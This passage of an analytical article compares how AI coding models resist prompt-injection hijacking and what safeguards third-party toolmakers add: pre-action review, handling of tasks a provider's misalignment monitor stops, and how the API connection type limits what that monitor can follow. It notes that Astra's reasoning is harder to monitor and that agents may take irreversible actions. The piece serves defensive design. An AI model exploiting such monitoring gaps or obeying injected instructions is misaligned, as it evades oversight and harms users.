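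OpenAI's internal test shows a larger improvement, with Astra resisting 99.79% of indirect attacks and Sol 96.23%. The failure rate therefore fell about 18-fold, compared with roughly threefold in Gray Swan's test. The two tests count success differently, but the gap may also reflect Astra's training, because OpenAI generated the internal attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and used the same approach to train Astra. Gray Swan's test is probably the better guide to how Astra handles unfamiliar attacks. However, Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, so the improvement may not come entirely from training.

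Google reported a "significant leap" in Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance to hijacking, as measured by Gray Swan, but its launch post didn't include the number of attacks or their success rate. A model can improve a lot and still be easier to hijack than its competitors, so the reported improvement doesn't show whether Gemini 3.8 Flash is safer than Astra in a harness that offers both.

Google defends its own products against prompt injection both in the model and in the software around it. *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* describes protections for Gemini in the Gemini app and in Workspace, Google's office software. In a later post on Workspace, Google distinguishes making the model more resistant from improving the application's defences. A toolmaker that buys Gemini through the API gets the more resistant model but has to build the application's defences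 itself.

### What a third-party toolmaker has to supply

The most important safeguard for a toolmaker to add is a check before risky actions, because OpenAI's monitor may react too late. The toolmaker can ask the user to approve them, as Kilo does, or have a second model review commands, as Codex does. A multi-model tool could use a cheap model for this. If Gemini 3.8 Flash reviewed 20 commands, reading 5,000 tokens and writing 200 each time, the reviews would cost about 9 cents at autumn 2026 prices. The hotel fix cost about $2.70 on Astra with caching, so cost would rarely be a reason to skip the reviews. The toolmaker would still have to test whether Gemini blocked the right commands.

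The harness also has to handle tasks that OpenAI stops. In ChatGPT and Codex, a user may be able to review the flagged action and let the agent continue. Through the API, the task stops, and the harness can't resume that conversation. If this happened while the agent was correcting the hotel's bills, the harness would need its own record of which bills the agent had already corrected, or a new session might correct some of them twice. OpenAI warns that the monitor will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running jobs, so a toolmaker should plan for this even if its users do nothing wrong.

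What the monitor can do depends on how the harness connects to OpenAI. If the harness uses the Responses interface with persistent reasoning or a WebSocket (a continuous connection), OpenAI can follow a whole task and pause it automatically. Without either, OpenAI still monitors each request and can send an alert, but it can't link the requests together or pause the conversation. OpenAI doesn't apply this monitor in the older Chat Completions interface, but coding agents can't use that interface with Astra.

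Preserving reasoning between requests was also one of the two settings behind Astra's much higher score on ARC-AGI-3, so a harness that doesn't preserve reasoning can lose both protection and performance. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's.

Some of the remaining safeguards are in the instructions the model receives. OpenAI says that Astra is more sensitive than earlier models to text in files such as AGENTS.md, and strongly recommends checking those files. One of its sample prompts for making Astra stop less often includes "You don't need user permission for reversible tasks". That may be sensible for editing code in a separate copy of a project. It is riskier for the hotel's bills, because the agent has to judge whether a change is reversible, and sending a guest the wrong bill can't be undone.

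A toolmaker with many customers should also use OpenAI's safety identifier field to show which user sent each request. OpenAI can then act against one abusive user without restricting the whole application. When users bring their own API keys, their requests already run under their accounts, so the toolmaker has less to manage.

These arrangements don't carry over when a user switches from Astra to another company's model. In its model card for Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google describes no equivalent of OpenAI's misalignment monitor and doesn't say which safeguards apply in which product. Kilo also lets developers use an open-weight model on their own computers, where no provider monitors it. A tool that offers all three options needs either checks strong enough for the least protected one or separate rules for each.
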